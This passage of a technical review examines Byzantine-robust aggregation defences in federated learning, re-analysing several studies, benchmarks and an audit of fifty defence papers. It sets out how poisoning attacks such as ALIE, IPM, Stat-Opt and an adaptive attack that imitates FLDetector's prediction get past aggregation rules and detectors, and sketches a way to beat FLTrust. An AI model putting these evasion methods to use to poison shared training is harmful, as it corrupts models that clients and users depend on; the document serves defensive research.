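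The training algorithm matters as much as the dataset. Under FedAvg, all nine methods scored between 75.4% and 78.5% against ALIE on IID CIFAR-10. If the gradient held steady over the 50 local steps and the noise were independent from step to step, the ratio of an update's variance to its squared length would fall by a factor of 50. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that honest clients' updates pointed in almost the same direction under FedAvg on IID data, while under FedSGD many pairs of honest clients pointed in partly opposite directions.

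A larger batch also reduces the noise. Li and colleagues repeated the ALIE test on IID CIFAR-10 with FedSGD at batch sizes of 64, 128, 512 and 2,500, the last being a client's entire dataset. Going from 64 to 2,500 cuts the variance between clients by a factor of about 39, so ALIE's shift becomes about six times smaller. Plain averaging, AutoGM, the trimmed mean, centered clipping and ClippedClustering all improved as the batches grew, but even at 2,500 only ClippedClustering reached acceptable accuracy.

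That is a poor return for 39 times as much computation per round. Client-side momentum can reduce the noise at almost no cost.

Karimireddy and colleagues wrote that the median and Krum may suffice for standard image recognition with large batches, because the noise from honest workers is then nearly Gaussian. Li and colleagues do not list either rule among those that improved under ALIE.

### ClippedClustering, the home entry

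Clustering, which goes back to work by Sattler and colleagues in 2020, compares directions instead of distances. The server computes the cosine distance between every pair of updates:

$$1 - \frac{\langle x_i, x_j\rangle}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_j\rVert}$$

This distance is 0 for two updates with the same direction and 2 for opposite ones. The server then repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between them until two groups are left, and averages the updates in the larger one.

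The grouping ignores length, so an attacker can send a very long update whose direction looks normal. To prevent this, ClippedClustering shortens every update that is longer than the median length of all updates received since training began, before grouping them. A minority of attackers can't control that median, and nobody has to choose a clipping radius.

Because the threshold is a median over the whole history, it falls too slowly if honest updates shrink as the model converges. A malicious update can then be longer than an honest one, as under norm bounding.

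On IID data, ClippedClustering had the highest accuracy in 14 of the 24 attack tests and tied for it in another. Some of its wins on MNIST were by a few hundredths of a point, but others were large. Under IPM at $\varepsilon = 100$ on CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, it scored 81.32%, the next-best rule scored 66.69%, and clustering without clipping scored 10.00%. The unclipped version probably failed because a single wrong grouping in 6,000 rounds lets vectors a hundred times too long into the average, while clipping keeps the effect of the same mistake small.

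Under ALIE the result was the opposite, with Clustering reaching 77.48% on CIFAR-10 with FedSGD and ClippedClustering falling to 10.00%. Li and colleagues don't explain the gap. Clipping doesn't change the angle between two vectors, so given the same updates both methods would form the same groups. Any difference must come from the averaging, or from chance in a single run. ALIE vectors can be shorter than honest updates, in which case clipping shortens the honest updates and leaves the attackers' unchanged.

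The winner, ClippedClustering, was one of two rules among the eight that the organisers had designed themselves. The other, AutoGM, did badly, which suggests that they reported the results honestly. The design of the test is a bigger reason for caution about the win. The organisers knew all five attacks when they built ClippedClustering, while the designers of Krum and the median had never seen ALIE or IPM. The attacks also ran at fixed strengths that nobody had tuned against an angle-based rule such as ClippedClustering. In addition, ClippedClustering adjusts its clipping length to the task, while centered clipping, its closest relative in the test, used a radius that the paper does not give.

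The scoring also favors ClippedClustering. On IID CIFAR-10 with FedAvg, it ranked first under four of the six attack settings, but its accuracy fell to 63.07% under label flipping. The median never fell below 65.01%, so it ranks first in that part of the table by worst-case accuracy.

Li and colleagues built an attack on their own rule. The attacker knows all the honest updates and groups them as the server would. It then measures how similar the two honest groups are and picks the direction farthest from the honest mean that is still similar enough to the larger group to be merged with it. It scales the vector to the clipping length.

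With FedSGD on IID data, ClippedClustering tolerated up to 15% of such attackers. Above 25%, the loss fluctuated or rose. On non-IID data, the models diverged at 15%. With FedAvg on IID MNIST, the models converged at every attacker fraction tested. Accuracy did not always fall when the loss rose. In one run on non-IID MNIST, the loss reached 100,000, the plot's upper limit, while accuracy stayed at 92%. The attack had severely distorted the model's predicted probabilities without changing which class ranked highest.

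ClippedClustering was the only rule in the study to face an attack built specifically for it and tuned to each round's updates, so it was tested harder than the other rules. The main table, where ClippedClustering ranks first, does not include the results of that attack.

Li and colleagues also varied the number of attackers, but only for FedAvg on IID CIFAR-10, one of the easier settings. Under IPM at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, one attacker among 20 lowered the accuracy of Krum, the geometric median and AutoGM by about 10%. The median, the trimmed mean and ClippedClustering degraded more slowly under most attacks, though label flipping hurt ClippedClustering more as the fraction of attackers grew. Centered clipping and plain Clustering were vulnerable to Gaussian noise, sign flipping and IPM at $\varepsilon = 100$ even with a single attacker.

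### Why centered clipping failed against huge updates

That last result is surprising because centered clipping is designed to limit the effect of huge updates. In one step, $f$ attackers can move the centre by at most $f\tau/n$, however long their vectors are. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to the large magnitude of the attacks, but clipping removes large magnitudes.

The bound is correct. It is also an absolute length, and it protects the model only if the honest update is long by comparison.

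Take 5 attackers among 20 who all push in the direction $u$, a vector of length one, and assume that the honest updates lie within the radius and so escape clipping. With $\bar g$ as the honest mean, one clipping step gives

$$v' = v + \tfrac{15}{20}(\bar g - v) + \tfrac{5}{20}\,\tau u$$

The attackers' push in that step is $\tau/4$. Repeating the step adds further pushes while the honest updates pull the centre back, and the two balance at

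$$v = \bar g + \frac{\tau}{3}\,u$$

Under IPM the attackers send vectors directly opposite to the honest mean $\bar g$, and the aggregate points backwards whenever $\bar g$ is shorter than $\tau/3$. With a radius of 5, that limit is about 1.67, and gradients shrink as training goes on. Once $\bar g$ is shorter than about 0.07, even vectors sent at $\varepsilon = 100$ fit inside the radius, so the server computes the plain mean.

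Gaussian noise works more slowly. The noise in this study has a mean of 0.1, so about 30% of the length of each noise vector points in the same direction every round. For a model with 100,000 parameters and a radius of 5, this moves the model by about 0.05 per FedSGD round at the initial learning rate. Over the first 2,000 rounds, this adds up to about 0.3 per parameter, unless the honest gradients counteract it.

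The 2023 study doesn't report its clipping radius. fedlib, the code library the group published later, sets 5.0 by default, although the description in the same file gives 10.0. It repeats the clipping step five times and starts each round from the previous round's centre. An independent version proposed on GitHub, *Implement CenteredClip in averager*, defaults to a radius of 1.0 and 20 repetitions. With 5 attackers among 20, radii of 5.0, 10.0 and 1.0 give reversal limits of 1.67, 3.33 and 0.33. None of these radii is confirmed as the one used in the 2023 study.

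If nothing gets clipped, centered clipping is identical to plain averaging. In the published results for MNIST with FedSGD, the accuracies of the two rules agree to within a hundredth of a point in 10 of the 14 columns. The radius was evidently so large that honest updates almost never reached it, so on that task the study was in effect testing the plain mean.

Two other test conditions were unfavourable to centered clipping. Karimireddy and colleagues designed it to work with client-side momentum, and their experiments show a marked drop under ALIE without it. Li and colleagues note that the proof covers attackers making up at most 15% of clients, while most of their tests had 25%. Neither condition fully explains the poor results, since a single attacker (5% of clients) was enough to do damage under FedAvg, where the server adds the whole aggregate to the model with no learning rate to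 shrink it.

Centered clipping later did best in Xu and colleagues' comparison of rules on MNIST but diverged in Parsa and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10. Such mixed results are expected, because the radius decides how well the rule does. The 2023 table shows the rule failing at one unreported setting, so that failure shouldn't be held against the rule in general.

### Blades

The group turned its experiments into a public simulator for attacks and defences, introduced in *Blades* (Li, Ju and colleagues, 2022), and by 2024 had expanded it into a benchmark suite.

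Blades has three layers. The top layer contains the server, the clients and the training algorithm. Below it, the Ray framework spreads the work over processors, and a data layer splits and loads the datasets. Users add an attack by writing a short function that Blades calls at a fixed point in training. Label flipping takes one line of code, which runs at the start of each batch. ALIE takes a few more lines, which run after local training, when the function can read all the honest updates.

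Experiments start from a configuration file. The paper's sample file combines five numbers of attackers, three rules, three momentum values and two attacks, for a total of 90 runs of 2,000 rounds each. In the group's timing test, a round took 4.5 seconds with 64 clients and 34.5 seconds with 512. At those speeds, the 90 runs would take more than nine days with 64 clients and about 72 days with 512 if they ran one after another. This partly explains why benchmarks use dozens of clients and not the thousands that Shejwalkar and colleagues ask for.

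Li and colleagues sort attacks into five levels by what the attacker knows and can do, an assumption that many papers leave the reader to work out. On levels 1 and 2, a malicious client has only its own data and model. From level 3 on, malicious clients can pool information, and on levels 4 and 5 they also read the honest updates. ALIE appears on levels 2 to 4, depending on whether the attackers estimate the honest spread from their own updates or observe it. Only attacks tailored to a particular rule, such as those of Fang and colleagues, reach level 5.

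The Blades repository lists nine robust rules: Multi-Krum, six of the rules from the 2023 study, and two others, DnC and SignGuard. Under DnC, the server finds the direction in which the updates vary most and drops updates that lie far out along it. SignGuard filters updates by their length and by the signs of their coordinates.

The published experiments cover the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, DnC, SignGuard and ClippedClustering, but not centered clipping. They use 60 clients and train a convolutional network on Fashion MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and a ResNet, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. The attacks are those of the 2023 study plus Min-Max. Each test ran with five seeds by default, an improvement on the earlier study.

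Many of the 2023 results held in Blades. Label flipping and sign flipping did little harm to most rules when clients sent single gradients, while ALIE and Min-Max did a lot. ALIE was again much stronger on very uneven data. The three older rules were the weakest. With 20 local steps per round, ClippedClustering withstood all the attacks with little loss, but none of them was aimed at it, so the reservation about rules tested by their own designers applies here too.

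On Fashion MNIST, Gaussian noise from 10% of the clients defeated four of the robust rules. Li and colleagues found that the honest clients' own gradients had exploded, meaning they had grown without limit. Two common remedies, capping the length of each gradient and normalising the values inside the network, made training stable again. Whether a rule passes this test could therefore depend on a detail of the network that has nothing to do with aggregation.

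Differential privacy, in which each client adds noise to its update to hide individual records, lowered accuracy further. A smaller privacy budget $\epsilon$ means more noise. At $\epsilon = 1$, with ALIE attackers making up 10% of the clients, every rule did little better than guessing. At $\epsilon = 100$, the noise made hardly any difference.

The most useful numbers come from the momentum test, on CIFAR-10 under ALIE. These are the accuracies with 20% of the clients malicious:

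| Rule | No momentum | Momentum at the server | Momentum at the clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 73.5% | 59.9% | 85.9% |
| Median | 27.9% | 14.3% | 52.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 66.7% | 41.3% | 81.7% |
| DnC | 68.6% | 50.0% | 83.6% |
| ClippedClustering | 73.2% | 41.5% | 83.1% |

Client-side momentum helped every rule, as El Mhamdi and colleagues had found in 2021. Server momentum hurt every rule at this fraction of malicious clients, but with only 10% malicious it raised accuracy by about 2 points for every rule except the median. The paper's conclusion that server momentum makes a system more vulnerable therefore depends on the number of attackers.

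The first column also differs from the best-known result of the 2023 study, in which ALIE reduced the accuracy of the plain mean, the trimmed mean and ClippedClustering to 10% on CIFAR-10. With the same attack and dataset, and again with single gradients and no momentum, the three rules now kept between 67% and 73%. The network was different, there were three times as many clients, and the malicious share was 20% instead of 25%. Li and colleagues did not test which of these changes made the difference. Chance may also have played a part. The median's 27.9% has a standard deviation of 10.7 points over the seeds, so a single run is weak evidence about a rule that is close to failing.

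In eight of the nine combinations of malicious fraction and momentum, the highest accuracy belonged to plain averaging, as in the original ALIE experiments.

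## An audit of fifty defence papers

The tables of Li and colleagues show how far a rule's score depends on the test conditions. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) examined which conditions researchers choose when testing their own defences. They classified the experiments in 50 papers, described six common pitfalls, and re-ran three defences under harder conditions. Their audit extends a workshop paper by four of the five researchers, *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (2023). Two of them, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, already had a position in the debate, having designed attacks and argued for realistic corruption fractions.

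### The sample and the six pitfalls

Khan and colleagues call the 50 papers "top-tier" but give no search terms, venue list or inclusion criteria. They say in the workshop paper that the 50 come from the previous five years, though one of them, Auror, dates from 2016. They cite 19 of the 50 as preprints, some of which later appeared at conferences. The sample includes the papers behind Krum, the trimmed mean, Bulyan, RFA and centered clipping.

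The 2025 version kept the 2023 list and added no newer papers. The percentages therefore describe these 50 papers from 2016 to 2023 and are an unreliable estimate for the whole field or for current practice.

The appendix has a table with one row per paper, so readers can check the percentages. The right-hand column below is a count of the rows in Khan and colleagues' table.

| Pitfall | Share given in the text | Count in the table of 50 papers |
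|---|---|---|
| Easy dataset (MNIST) | about 30% | 35 (70%) use MNIST, 7 (14%) use nothing else |
| IID data | about 50% | 22 (44%) |
| Slow training with FedSGD | about 40% | 20 (40%), plus one that uses FedSGD and FedAvg |
| Narrow setting | only 24% test cross-device | 12 (24%), of which 6 also test cross-silo |
| Naive attacks | about 40% | 14 (28%) use only simple attacks, 20 (40%) with those that add a backdoor |
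| Global accuracy only | only 4% report per-client results | 1 (2%) does |

The MNIST figure is the only one that doesn't match the table. According to the abstract, around 30% of the papers "solely use" MNIST, while the body describes MNIST as "constituting 30% of the works", and the table supports neither reading. The workshop paper probably explains the figure, since it reports that 30% of the papers base most of their conclusions on MNIST alone. Khan and colleagues give examples of papers that use only MNIST and of others that use several datasets but rely on MNIST for their main claims. The 30% is therefore a judgement about emphasis, and readers can't reproduce it by counting the papers that use MNIST.

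The 40% figure for naive attacks (Gaussian noise, label flipping, sign flipping and bit flipping) matches the table only if it includes six papers that also tested a backdoor. Three of the 14 papers that tested only simple attacks appeared before 2019, when ALIE and IPM did not yet exist. It would be unfair to blame Blanchard and colleagues for not using an attack from two years later, but anyone who cites their results today should know that they didn't test against it.

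Some of the entries are doubtful too. The table lists only Gaussian noise for Blanchard and colleagues, who also ran the "omniscient" attack. It lists Gaussian noise for Yin and colleagues as well, but their Byzantine workers trained on flipped labels. These errors barely change the totals, and the main findings hold after the recount: close to half of the papers used IID data, three quarters never tried a cross-device setting, and almost none looked at individual clients.

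### The trimmed mean on harder data

To measure how much the pitfalls matter, Khan and colleagues tested three defences that work in different ways: the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover. In most tests, 20% of the clients were malicious. Tests on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 used 100 clients each, and tests on FEMNIST used 300.

The main attack, Stat-Opt, is the trimmed-mean version of the 2020 attack by Fang and colleagues, which pushes each coordinate against the sign of the honest mean. The second, Dyn-Opt, works like Min-Max but searches for the largest shift that gets past the aggregation rule in use.

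With FedAvg and the trimmed mean, Stat-Opt lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 96.7% on MNIST, from 82% to 65% on FEMNIST and from 82% to 50% on CIFAR-10. (Khan and colleagues describe the MNIST loss as under 1%, but their figures show a loss of two points.) Tests on MNIST alone would have made the trimmed mean look nearly immune to the attack.

The way researchers split the data can hide a weakness just as well. Khan and colleagues compared the Dirichlet split with one from Fang and colleagues, which they call FCJ. It divides the clients into as many groups as there are classes. A share $b$ of each class goes to that class's own group, the rest goes to the other groups, and within a group the clients divide the data at random. With ten classes, $b=0.1$ gives IID data and $b=0.9$ gives very uneven groups. These are the results for the trimmed mean on Fashion MNIST:

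| Data split | No attack | Stat-Opt |
|---|---|---|
| FCJ, b = 0.1 | 89% | 84% |
| FCJ, b = 0.9 | 84% | 75% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 88% | 80% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 86% | 59% |

Without an attack, accuracy is slightly lower on the most uneven FCJ split than on the most uneven Dirichlet split, but under attack it is 16 points higher. Clients in the same FCJ group hold the same mix of classes, so their updates stay close together and leave an attacker little room. Under the Dirichlet split, every client holds a different mix. Papers using either split could accurately call their data "non-IID", and accuracy without an attack would not reveal the gap. Dyn-Opt did even more damage, leaving accuracy at 51% at $\alpha=0.1$.

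Part of that drop may come from trimming rather than the attack. Khan and colleagues define the number of values to trim as the number of compromised clients. If they followed that definition in the runs without an attack, the server trimmed nothing in those runs, so the drop includes harm from both the attack and the trimming. Chen and colleagues found that trimming alone can do considerable harm on very uneven data.

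The third pitfall, slow training, has the weakest support. Khan and colleagues argue that FedAvg is more robust than FedSGD because it converges faster and leaves the attacker fewer rounds. The original FedRecover paper had reported that accuracy on MNIST with FedSGD fell from 96% to 81% under attack over 2,000 rounds. With FedAvg, accuracy reached 98.7% in 50 rounds, and the attack lowered it by two points. But Khan and colleagues tuned FedAvg for accuracy and took the FedSGD settings from earlier papers, so the improvement could be due to tuning rather than the algorithm. FedAvg may instead be more robust because its updates are less noisy, which made ALIE nearly harmless on IID data in tests by Li and colleagues.

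### FLDetector and an attack that imitates its prediction

An aggregation rule limits what malicious clients can do in each round but leaves them in the system. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, proposed finding and removing them. Their idea is that an honest client's update should change gradually as the model changes, while a crafted one need not. The server predicts client $k$'s next update from its previous one:

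$$\hat g_t^{\,k} = g_{t-1}^{\,k} + \hat H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Here $\hat H_t$ approximates how gradients change as the model's parameters change. The server estimates it from earlier rounds with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method. A client's suspicion score is the distance between its predicted and actual updates over the last few rounds. If the scores fall into separate clusters, the server removes the clients with the higher scores and restarts training.

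Khan and colleagues first made the tasks harder by adding slight noise to the images or the labels. On MNIST and Fashion MNIST, the detector still flagged every attacker and no honest client. On FEMNIST, it flagged no clients. They attribute this to the variety of handwriting, which spreads honest updates so widely that a malicious one does not stand out.

They then wrote an adaptive attack. The malicious client computes the server's prediction and sends it with a small addition:

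$$g_t^{\,k} = g_{t-1}^{\,k} + \hat H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}) + p$$

The vector $p$ points in a harmful direction, and its length equals the average gap between predicted and actual messages across clients, so the attacker's score is ordinary. Because the server predicts each message from the client's previous one, it also accepts all the earlier additions as normal. If $p$ keeps the same direction, the deviation grows each round without raising the score.

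With 20% malicious clients, the detector made these errors:

| Dataset | FedSGD: honest clients removed | FedSGD: attackers missed | FedAvg: honest clients removed | FedAvg: attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Fashion MNIST | 62% | 30% | 6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35% | 33% | 17% | 67% |
| FEMNIST | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

On MNIST with FedSGD, the server would throw out 36 of the 80 honest clients and keep all 20 attackers. The attackers' share would rise from 20% to 31%, which is worse than having no detector. Khan and colleagues tested 32 combinations of dataset, training algorithm and malicious fraction, and the detector caught every attacker in only two, both on CIFAR-10 with FedSGD.

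The FEMNIST row is not evidence that the adaptive attack works, because the detector missed every attacker there even without it. Khan and colleagues also took the results on data without added noise from the original paper, so they have no control run on ordinary FEMNIST to rule out a fault in their own setup. More importantly, they report how often attackers escaped detection but not how far the model's accuracy fell. An attacker can always escape detection by behaving well, so an evasion rate alone doesn't measure harm.

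Other work reaches similar conclusions about detection. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that FLDetector could not identify attackers accurately in many cases, and attributes this to non-IID data. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) describes detection methods as prone to accusing honest clients in complex scenarios. Both papers introduce a competing method, which creates an incentive to find fault with existing ones.

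### FedRecover against plain retraining

Detection usually comes late, after the attackers have already damaged the model. The safe remedy is to remove them and train again from scratch, which costs the remaining clients a whole second training. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, tried to avoid most of that cost. The server stores every model and every update from the first training. In the second, it estimates what each remaining client would have sent:

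$$\hat g_t^{\,k} = \bar g_t^{\,k} + \hat H_t^{\,k}\,(\hat w_t - \bar w_t)$$

The barred quantities come from the stored history, and $\hat w_t$ is the recovered model so far. Errors in these estimates can build up, so the server asks clients for real updates in the first few rounds, at regular intervals, in the last few rounds, and whenever an estimate looks abnormally large. In one MNIST test with 40 malicious clients running a backdoor attack, Cao and colleagues matched retraining while saving the clients 88% of the work on average.

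Khan and colleagues couldn't obtain the code, so they wrote their own version, which reproduced the original pattern on the easy datasets. On MNIST, an attack cut accuracy to 80% and recovery raised it to 91%, compared with 92% without an attack. On Fashion MNIST, recovery raised accuracy from 64% to 72.7%, compared with 75.2% without an attack. But on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, the recovered model stayed 11 and 19 points below the no-attack accuracy. Even when nobody attacked, replacing real updates with estimates lowered accuracy from 82% to 79% on FEMNIST and from 66% to 61% on CIFAR-10.

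The strongest evidence against FedRecover is that on FEMNIST it did no better than retraining from scratch with the same number of rounds of real updates. FedRecover used real updates in about 40 of 200 rounds and reached about 76%, while retraining for 40 rounds reached about 80%. With more frequent corrections, FedRecover reached 81% but needed real updates in 85 rounds, and retraining for 85 rounds did at least as well.

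The original 88% saving is relative to a very slow baseline of 2,000 rounds, so it still leaves the equivalent of 240 rounds of real updates. FedAvg needed only 50 rounds to train fully on MNIST, but each round requires more computation from the client, so its advantage is clear only for communication. FedRecover must also store the history, which took about 200 GB for MNIST with FedSGD.

The workshop paper has a further set of results on Fashion MNIST with FedSGD, for different splits of the data:

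| Data split | Retrained from scratch | Poisoned model | After FedRecover |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCJ, b = 0.3 | 85.2% | 78.7% | 78.3% |
| FCJ, b = 0.7 | 85.2% | 61.1% | 72.6% |
| FCJ, b = 1.0 | 84.6% | 35.8% | 46.9% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.7 | 84.7% | 77.3% | 76.5% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.3 | 85.0% | 73.7% | 71.7% |

Khan and colleagues use these figures to argue that FedRecover does worse as the data become more uneven. In three of the five cases, the "recovered" model was slightly worse than the poisoned one it was meant to replace.

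All this assumes that the server has identified the attackers perfectly. Khan and colleagues also varied the detector's error rates on FEMNIST, where 60 of the 300 clients were malicious. With 10% of each kind of error, recovery reached 74%, and with 50% it reached 59%, only two points above the poisoned model. The 59% result is weaker evidence against recovery than it looks, because a detector that is wrong half the time is effectively choosing clients at random. It leaves 30 attackers and 120 honest clients, so the malicious share is still 20%. Both results were compared with a model trained only by honest clients. A model retrained with the same missed attackers would have been a fairer comparison, because those attackers would harm that model too.

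### A language task with 342,477 clients

Khan and colleagues ran the cross-device test on StackOverflow, a dataset of posts from the programming forum, and treated its 342,477 users as clients. They trained a small recurrent language model for 1,500 rounds, sampling 50 clients per round. The server took a plain average of the clients' updates and used the Adam optimiser to set the step.

Stat-Opt did serious damage when 20% of clients, or about 68,000 users, were malicious. It had no effect on the plain mean below 5%, according to one passage, or below 2%, according to another. Even 2% is far above the fractions that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. At those fractions, they had still measured some loss on three other datasets. Khan and colleagues present this as a reason to test on data made for federated learning.

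The attack may instead explain the difference between the two studies. At 2%, about 64% of rounds would include at least one attacker, and in the earlier study a single attacker could ruin the plain mean with one enormous update. Stat-Opt restrains its updates to get past rules that filter out extreme values, which is unnecessary when the server has no filter. The StackOverflow run therefore shows that one sophisticated attack fails at low fractions of attackers, not that plain averaging is safe. The test should have included an attack tailored to the mean, according to the audit's own fifth pitfall.

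Khan and colleagues left FLDetector and FedRecover out of this test because both need a steady record of each client's updates. In their example, a service with 1,000 clients samples 10 per round for 1,000 rounds, so each client takes part about once every 100 rounds. Participation is far sparser in StackOverflow, where 1,500 rounds allow 75,000 client visits, so about four fifths of the users would never take part.

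### Who bears the loss

A single accuracy figure can mislead because it averages over clients and classes. On FEMNIST with the trimmed mean, the global model reached 82% accuracy without an attack and 66% under Stat-Opt. Accuracy varied widely between clients in both cases, and under attack most clients fell below 66%, which is possible if the clients with the most test data did better than the rest. FedRecover raised the overall accuracy to 74%, but it still varied widely between clients.

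The test by class used CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean and AlexNet, an older image network. Khan and colleagues trained on the normal, balanced dataset, then removed 90% of the images from every class except class 0. This left 5,000 images in class 0 and 500 in each of the others.

| Accuracy | Balanced, no attack | Balanced, Stat-Opt | Imbalanced, no attack | Imbalanced, Stat-Opt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
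| Overall | 70.8% | 42.7% | 68% | 48% |
| Class 0 | 75.8% | 17.3% | 86.2% | 64.3% |
| Mean over classes | 70.8% | 42.7% | 52% | 27% |

The attack lowered overall accuracy less on the imbalanced data, by 20 points instead of 28, but it cut the mean accuracy over classes by about half. The figures imply that accuracy on the nine rare classes fell from about 48% to about 23% on average. This drop has little effect on overall accuracy because class 0 makes up more than half of the data.

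On imbalanced data, an aggregation rule that discards the few clients with rare classes can keep a high overall score, and so rank well, while the model fails on those classes. Malkani used balanced accuracy for the skin-lesion centres to try to catch this problem, but almost none of the 50 papers report a comparable figure.

### Weak points in the audit

Three re-runs are too few to show which defences hold up. Only one of the three, the trimmed mean, is an aggregation rule, and it dates from 2018. Khan and colleagues chose the three to represent different kinds of defence and acknowledge that another choice might have given other results. Their experiments can show that a pitfall can change a paper's conclusion, but not how many of the other 47 papers have conclusions that would no longer hold.

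The recommendations are also in tension. Khan and colleagues ask for the strongest attackers available, who know the server's rule and tailor their updates to it, but also for realistic deployments, in which such attackers would control a tiny share of the clients. The workshop paper calls a 20% share "unreasonable in practical FL settings" but uses it anyway to stay comparable with earlier work. Both demands can be met in principle, since an attacker with 0.1% of the phones can still send the worst possible update from each, but the audit doesn't test this. Its adaptive attack ran with 5% to 20% malicious clients in a cross-silo setting, and its one large cross-device run used an attack not adapted to the mean.

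Khan and colleagues' advice on datasets and algorithms contains a similar tension. They recommend giving up MNIST because attacks do too little damage on it, yet they also recommend adopting FedAvg, under which attacks do less damage. They can defend both choices as realistic, since real tasks are harder than MNIST and real services prefer FedAvg. That defence makes realism the aim of a benchmark, which is a different aim from reporting the lowest possible accuracy.

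Their ranking of attacks is also open to challenge. They treat label flipping and random noise as inherently weak, but in the later FLPoison benchmark, simple attacks did the most damage on average. A sophisticated attack is a harder test only for the defences it is suited to beat, so dropping simple attacks would leave other weaknesses untested.

The models are modest by current standards: small convolutional networks, a 20-layer ResNet, AlexNet and a recurrent network with a 10,000-word vocabulary. CIFAR-10 accuracy without an attack varied between tests, at 82% in the trimmed-mean test, 66% in the FedRecover test and 71% in the test by class.

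*BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, describes similar problems in that neighbouring field, including inconsistent settings and unrealistic threat models. Its code review also found that bugs in the official code for several attacks had inflated their reported success. Such bugs can make a sound defence look weak, whereas Khan and colleagues looked only for choices that flatter a defence.

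## Seventeen defences against fifteen attacks: FLPoison

Khan and colleagues re-ran only three defences. The same month, February 2025, Zhang, Liu and colleagues published *SoK* with a code library, FLPoison, and reported on 17 defences against 15 attacks. Two datasets, two training algorithms and two ways of splitting the data bring the total to 2,040 combinations. The study also included runs with plain averaging and runs without an attack.

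Eight of the attacks are model poisoning attacks: Gaussian noise, sign flipping, ALIE, IPM, Fang and colleagues' attack, Min-Max, Min-Sum and Mimic. The other seven involve poisoned data, and most are backdoors.

### The set-up, and what FedAvg means

The MNIST model was LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, and the CIFAR-10 model was ResNet-18. The non-IID split used a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. All clients took part in every round, with a batch size of 64 and momentum of 0.9. The learning rate started at 0.01 and fell by a factor of 100 halfway through training and again after 80% of it.

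The settings for the two training algorithms differed in an important way:

| | FedSGD | FedOpt |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 50 | 20 |
| Byzantine clients | 24 (48%) | 4 (20%) |
| Length, MNIST | 500 rounds | 500 rounds of 5 local epochs |
| Length, CIFAR-10 | 800 rounds | 500 rounds of 5 local epochs |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that model poisoning does more damage under FedSGD, and suggest that several local steps per round make updates more stable. They may be right, and Li and colleagues had found the same for ALIE. But the FedSGD runs also had more than twice the share of attackers, so FLPoison's results can't show how much of the extra damage came from the algorithm.

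Many papers use the name FedAvg for FedOpt. In strict FedAvg, each client sends its whole trained model and the server averages the models. In FedOpt, each client sends only the change to its model, and the server applies the aggregate with its own learning rate. Zhang and colleagues checked the algorithm descriptions and code of backdoor papers that claim to use FedAvg and found that some use FedOpt with a server learning rate of 1. By this definition, Li and colleagues' FedAvg runs also used FedOpt.

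For plain averaging, it makes no difference whether clients send updates or complete models, because adding the old model to every update adds it to the average. The same is true of the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median, but not of rules that measure the length or direction of the vectors. Suppose the model is a vector of length 100, and two clients make opposite changes of length 1, both at right angles to it. The cosine distance between the two changes is 2, the largest possible, but between the two complete models it is 0.0002. A server that compared the directions of complete models could hardly distinguish an attacker from other clients, so a paper on an angle-based defence tested under "FedAvg" needs to specify which vectors the clients send.

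*BackFed* recommends a low server learning rate as protection against poisoning. FLPoison fixed the rate at 1, so its results do not include any protection a lower rate would have added to each defence.

### How FLTrust, DnC and FLAME work

Three defences stand out in the results, and they work in quite different ways.

FLTrust gives the server a small clean dataset. In each round the server trains on it and computes an update $g_0$ of its own, then gives every client a trust score, the cosine of the angle between the client's update and $g_0$, with negative values set to zero:

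$$S_i = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\langle x_i, g_0\rangle}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\right\}$$

It rescales all the updates to the length of $g_0$ and averages them with the scores as weights:

$$\mathrm{FLTrust}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \frac{1}{\sum_j S_j}\sum_i S_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert x_i\rVert}\,x_i$$

In the earlier example, three honest clients send (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), and the attacker sends (−4, −5, −6). If the server's own update is (4, 5, 6), the attacker's vector points in exactly the opposite direction and gets a score of zero. The output is (3.60, 4.91, 6.23), about 0.47 from the honest mean. Making the attacker's vector a hundred times longer would not change the output.

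FLTrust does not need an honest majority, since trust comes from the server's data, but it can still fail. In a large model with noisy gradients, an honest update may have a cosine of only 0.2 with $g_0$. An attacker who can estimate $g_0$ can match that cosine and point the rest of the vector in a harmful direction. If 24 of 50 clients use the same harmful direction, their harmful components add up while the honest noise mostly cancels. The aggregate then has a useful component 0.2 times as long as $g_0$ and a harmful component 0.47 times as long. None of the attacks in FLPoison was built to do this.

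DnC, one of the rules in Blades, removes outliers along the direction in which the updates vary most. To save time, the server uses only a random subset of the coordinates. It subtracts the mean and computes the top singular vector to find that direction. Each update's outlier score is its squared distance from the mean along that direction. The server drops a number of updates proportional to $f$, starting with the highest scores, and averages the rest.

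On the four example updates, the honest clients score about 0.6, 19 and 91, and the attacker scores 173. Dropping only the attacker's update leaves exactly the honest mean. The honest client that sent (7, 8, 9) has the second-highest score, so a server that dropped two updates would also discard that client's update. When the data is uneven, differences among honest clients can determine the line of greatest disagreement.

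FLAME was designed to defend against backdoors. The server clusters the updates by angle with HDBSCAN, which does not need the number of clusters to be set in advance, and keeps the updates that point in similar directions. It shortens any that are longer than the median to the median length, as ClippedClustering does, and averages them. Then it adds Gaussian noise to remove any remaining traces of a backdoor. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of $\lambda$ times the median length, where $\lambda$ depends on the privacy parameters.

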